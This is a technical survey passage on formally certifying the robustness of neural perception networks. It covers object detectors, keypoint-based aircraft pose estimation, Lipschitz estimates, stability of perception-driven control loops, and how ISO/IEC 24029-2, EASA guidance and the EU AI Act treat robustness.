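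*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. The detector takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells, or 845 in total. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. Such a proof does not require analyzing non-maximum suppression. It rules out a missed object at the detector's output, but not a false detection, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

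*Median smoothing*, from *Detection as Regression* (2020), can handle the jumps without analysing the detector. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and reports the median of each coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length r can move the median no further than the original percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and r = 36/255, these are roughly the 29th and 71st percentiles. These limits hold whatever the detector's slope, so the detector can include non-maximum suppression. The worst box within the limits gives the guaranteed IoU, and a label counts as certified only if its upper and lower bounds agree.

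As with smoothed classifiers, the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the smoothed output, here the median box. *COMMIT* (2024) applies smoothing to systems that combine camera images with point clouds from a sensor such as lidar. These systems predict three-dimensional boxes with seven parameters for position, size and rotation. The method converts intervals for these parameters into a lower bound on the IoU.

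### From keypoints to a pose

Many systems estimate an object's pose in two stages. A network locates known points on the object, called keypoints, in the image, and a geometric solver finds the position and orientation that best fit those points. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing studied this process for a parked aircraft with 23 keypoints. The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint and takes the location of the highest value as its estimate.

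Let v hold the 46 image coordinates and let ξ hold the six numbers that describe the pose. The solver minimises a squared error G(ξ, v), so the gradient of G with respect to ξ is zero at its answer. If the coordinates change by a small δv, the pose must change by a δξ that keeps this gradient at zero. With subscripts for derivatives, this means

G_ξξ δξ + G_ξv δv = 0

δξ = −G_ξξ⁻¹ G_ξv δv

The matrix −G_ξξ⁻¹ G_ξv is the solver's Jacobian. The formula is undefined if G_ξξ is singular. If G_ξξ is nearly singular, the problem is badly conditioned, meaning that some change of pose hardly alters the image, so a small error in the keypoints can produce a large error in the pose.

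Distance is a common source of bad conditioning. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels views a 30-metre aircraft side-on. At 100 metres, the aircraft is 300 pixels long in the image, and a one-pixel error in that length changes the estimated distance by about 0.33 metres. At 1,000 metres, it is 30 pixels long, and the same error changes the estimated distance by about 33 metres, while a one-pixel sideways shift corresponds to one metre. A keypoint certificate with the same pixel bound therefore gives a distance bound 100 times looser when the aircraft is ten times as far away.

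The position of the highest value in a heatmap moves in whole pixels. Its derivative is zero until it jumps, so multiplying the solver's Jacobian by the network's does not work. Luo, Wei and colleagues instead work backwards from the permitted pose errors, using the linear map from δv to δξ to convert limits on the pose into linear inequalities on the keypoint errors. Their verifier could not handle errors that depend on each other, so they give each keypoint its own limits inside the permitted set.

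Separate limits on each keypoint exclude many harmless errors. Suppose the pose error depends on the average of the 23 keypoint errors, and this average must not exceed one pixel. With equal separate limits, no keypoint may be off by more than one pixel. A joint limit would also accept a 20-pixel error in one keypoint if the others are correct.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, keep the joint limits. Their program

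1. computes a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network can produce in the region;
2. uses integer programming to search this set for heatmaps whose highest values break the joint limits;
3. certifies the network if no such heatmaps exist.

If the search does find some, the result is unknown, because the set also contains heatmaps that the network cannot produce.

Luo and Liu pasted people, vehicles and other airport objects into photographs of the aircraft, one object per copy. The region consists of all weighted averages of the original photograph and up to four of these copies. The table gives the results with four copies. The tolerances are for each rotation angle, translation along two axes, and translation along the third. The "random tests" column shows how often 100 random images from the region all met the tolerances.

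| Pasted objects | Tolerance | Random tests | Joint proof | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the aircraft | 10°, 4 m, 20 m | 100% | 97.0% | 53.0% |
| Beside the aircraft | 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Beside the aircraft | 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0% |
| Beside the aircraft | 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 90.7% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Overlapping it | 10°, 4 m, 20 m | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
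| Overlapping it | 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |
| Overlapping it | 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 89.0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Overlapping it | 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 67.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

At a tolerance of 5° or less, the method is usable only with the joint limits. They take longer to check than separate limits when objects overlap the aircraft, averaging 231 seconds compared with 66 at the loosest tolerance. The percentages exclude photographs whose keypoints missed the tolerance before any object was added. At the strictest tolerance, only 97 of the 200 original photographs qualified, so accuracy is a problem there even without added objects.

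The region is also less realistic than the pasted objects suggest. Averaging the original with a copy makes the pasted object semi-transparent, and averaging several copies produces several faint objects. An image of a solid vehicle parked two metres further along is generally outside the region. Luo, Wei and colleagues, who introduced this kind of region, note that it does not cover movement of the aircraft or the camera.

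Strictly, the proof covers only the keypoints, not the pose, because the limits on the keypoints come from a linear approximation of the solver. For the 30-metre aircraft at 100 metres, the linear rule converts a distance tolerance of 20 metres into a length tolerance of 60 pixels. But an aircraft that appears 60 pixels shorter, at 240 pixels, is 125 metres away, so the distance error is 25 metres, which exceeds the tolerance. Luo, Wei and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and include a scaling factor that shrinks the permitted set. This makes a violation less likely, but a guarantee for the pose would need a bound on the error of the linear approximation.

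### Predicting sensitivity from the architecture

Liu had also worked on predicting a perception network's sensitivity before training. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, wanted to give robot designers a formula based only on the network's dimensions and the spread of its weights. At the start of training the weights are random, so they treat the Jacobian as a random matrix and use a standard estimate of its largest singular value. For n inputs, m outputs, M layers and hidden layers of width d, the formula is

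L ≈ 2√d (√n + √m) α^M q^(M−1) / √((d + n)(d + m))

where α sets the spread of the weights and q describes the slope of the activation function.

The paper sets q to 1/2 for ReLU, which appears to be a mistake. It uses the variance of the slope, 1/4, where the derivation needs the mean of the squared slope, 1/2. The correct q is therefore the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71. The paper's experiment supports this correction. With α = 2 and q = 1/2, the formula gives the same constant at every depth, but Abuduweili and Liu report exponential growth with depth for α = 2. The corrected formula grows by a factor of 1.41 per layer.

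Training changes the result far more than the choice of q does. For a four-layer network of width 128 with α = 1, the formula gives less than 1 with either value of q, while the constant reported after training on MNIST digits was 102.5. Abuduweili and Liu suggest using the spread of the trained weights in the formula, but this assumes that the trained Jacobian still resembles a random matrix, an assumption they leave for future work. The formula also gives an estimate, not a sound bound.

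They also trained fully connected networks of several sizes and certified them with interval bounds for perturbations of length 1:

| Layers | Width | Weight penalty | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | None | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |
| 2 | 512 | None | 94.4% | 87.1% | 68.9 |
| 4 | 128 | None | 96.5% | 58.2% | 102.5 |
| 4 | 512 | None | 97.1% | 59.3% | 94.5 |
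| 4 | 128 | 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

Abuduweili and Liu conclude that shallow, wide networks tend to be more robust. However, the effect of width is small, and the effect of depth is hard to separate from the method, because interval bounds become looser with every layer. The last row also weakens the conclusion, because with a penalty on large weights, the four-layer network has a lower constant than any of the two-layer networks and almost the same certified accuracy. Later designs such as LipNeXt control the layers' norms directly, which has proved far more effective than relying on the network's shape to keep the constant small.

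### Perception error in a control loop

A controller uses the network's estimates many times a second, so what matters is whether errors die out or accumulate. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centreline, and suppose that without steering this distance grows by 40% per step. The controller subtracts half of the estimated distance. If e is the true distance minus the estimate, then

x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.5[x(t) − e(t)] = 0.9x(t) + 0.5e(t)

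If |e| is never more than 0.01, each step gives

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9|x(t)| + 0.005

The vehicle therefore settles within 0.005/0.1 = 0.05 of the centreline, wherever it starts. The loop can also recover from an occasional large error. If the detector picks the wrong box in a single frame and causes an error of 1, the vehicle moves 0.5 off course, and this deviation shrinks below 0.05 after 22 more steps.

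Perception error often grows as the vehicle leaves the conditions that the training images cover. Suppose that |e| is at most 0.01 + γ|x|. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ (0.9 + 0.5γ)|x(t)| + 0.005

This guarantees stability only if the factor in brackets is below 1, which requires γ < 0.2. The vehicle then settles within 0.005/(0.1 − 0.5γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.1 and 0.5 for γ = 0.18.

The factor γ concerns how the error changes with the vehicle's position and not with arbitrary pixels. Let g(x) be the image that the camera sees at position x. Position plays the same role here as the rotation angle or brightness shift did earlier, so the estimate has slope J g′(x), where J is the network's Jacobian at that image. The slope of the error is therefore

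de/dx = 1 − J g′(x)

For the error to change slowly, J g′(x) must be close to 1. The network should respond strongly to the one pattern of pixel changes that sideways movement produces, and weakly to all other changes. A low spectral norm can keep J g′(x) from getting close to 1, because J g′(x) is at most the spectral norm times the length of g′(x). A network that always returns zero has an unlimited certified radius, but its error is e = x. With γ = 1, the loop then becomes x(t+1) = 1.4x(t), and the vehicle runs off the taxiway.

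The limit of 0.2 is cautious because it ignores the direction of the error. If the estimate is s times the true distance, the loop multiplies x by 1.4 − 0.5s, so it is stable for s between 0.8 and 4.8. The argument with absolute values accepts only the range from 0.8 to 1.2 because it limits overestimates as tightly as underestimates, although here a moderate overestimate only makes the controller steer harder.

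An error bound learned from data holds only near the positions in that data, so a proof must also show that the vehicle stays near them. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) argues that a small perception error keeps the vehicle close to its intended path, which in turn keeps the error small. Under an additional robustness condition, these two effects keep the vehicle within a region around the training data.

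In the example, suppose the data support the error bound with γ = 0.1 for distances up to 0.3. A vehicle at 0.3 moves to at most 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.005 = 0.29, so it stays inside the region. If the data reach only 0.08, a vehicle at 0.08 may move to 0.081, where the error bound no longer applies. The paper's result also affects controller design, because a controller that reacts less to perception errors can keep the vehicle within a smaller region.

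*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) considers a perception module whose errors may be large and depend on the vehicle's state. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the module's outputs and the corresponding true states. For each perceived state, the model gives a set that contains the true state with high confidence. The method then trains a controller together with a *control barrier function*, which certifies that the vehicle stays in a safe set despite this uncertainty. The search for a controller can fail if the high-confidence sets are too large. The guarantee also depends on the Gaussian process, because it covers only true states that fall within those high-confidence sets.

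Neither method requires the network's Jacobian with respect to the pixels. A pixel certificate could still bound the effect of sensor noise at each position, which would account for part of the constant 0.01. The certificate would cover the whole path only if it held for every image the camera can produce there.

### What standards and law require

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. The British standards body's catalogue lists this edition as current (BSI, 2023). The standard's definitions of stability and sensitivity do not mention the Jacobian. Its stability criterion sets no numerical threshold, and developers choose both the property and the limit.

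The standard allows two forms of stability property, and both match measures described earlier. Checking whether the output varies by less than a threshold requires a sound bound over a region. Determining the size of a stable domain requires something like a certified radius. In either case, the developers must specify the inputs and outputs that the criterion covers.

The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, which is close to what singular values measure. But a sensitivity analysis meant to show that a network stays bounded must cover a domain, so the spectral norm at one image would not be enough.

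The standard also notes a weakness of local proofs. A guarantee that one car image keeps its label under rotations of up to 5°, for example, does not extend to other samples. A stability criterion must hold throughout the stated domain, not only on training or validation data. The standard adds that meaningful limits are harder to define when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. It also states that training data should represent the data the network will receive in use. Evidence that they do is often statistical, and the third part of the ISO series, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026.

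For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It sets objectives for a trained model's stability and its robustness in adverse conditions, but no limit on a Jacobian norm or Lipschitz constant. Local robustness is a small part of the evidence it describes. Applicants also have to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions and that performance carries over to new data, and assess the safety of the whole system.

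Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must address attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article prescribes no Jacobian measure or threshold. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate type-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components under that law.
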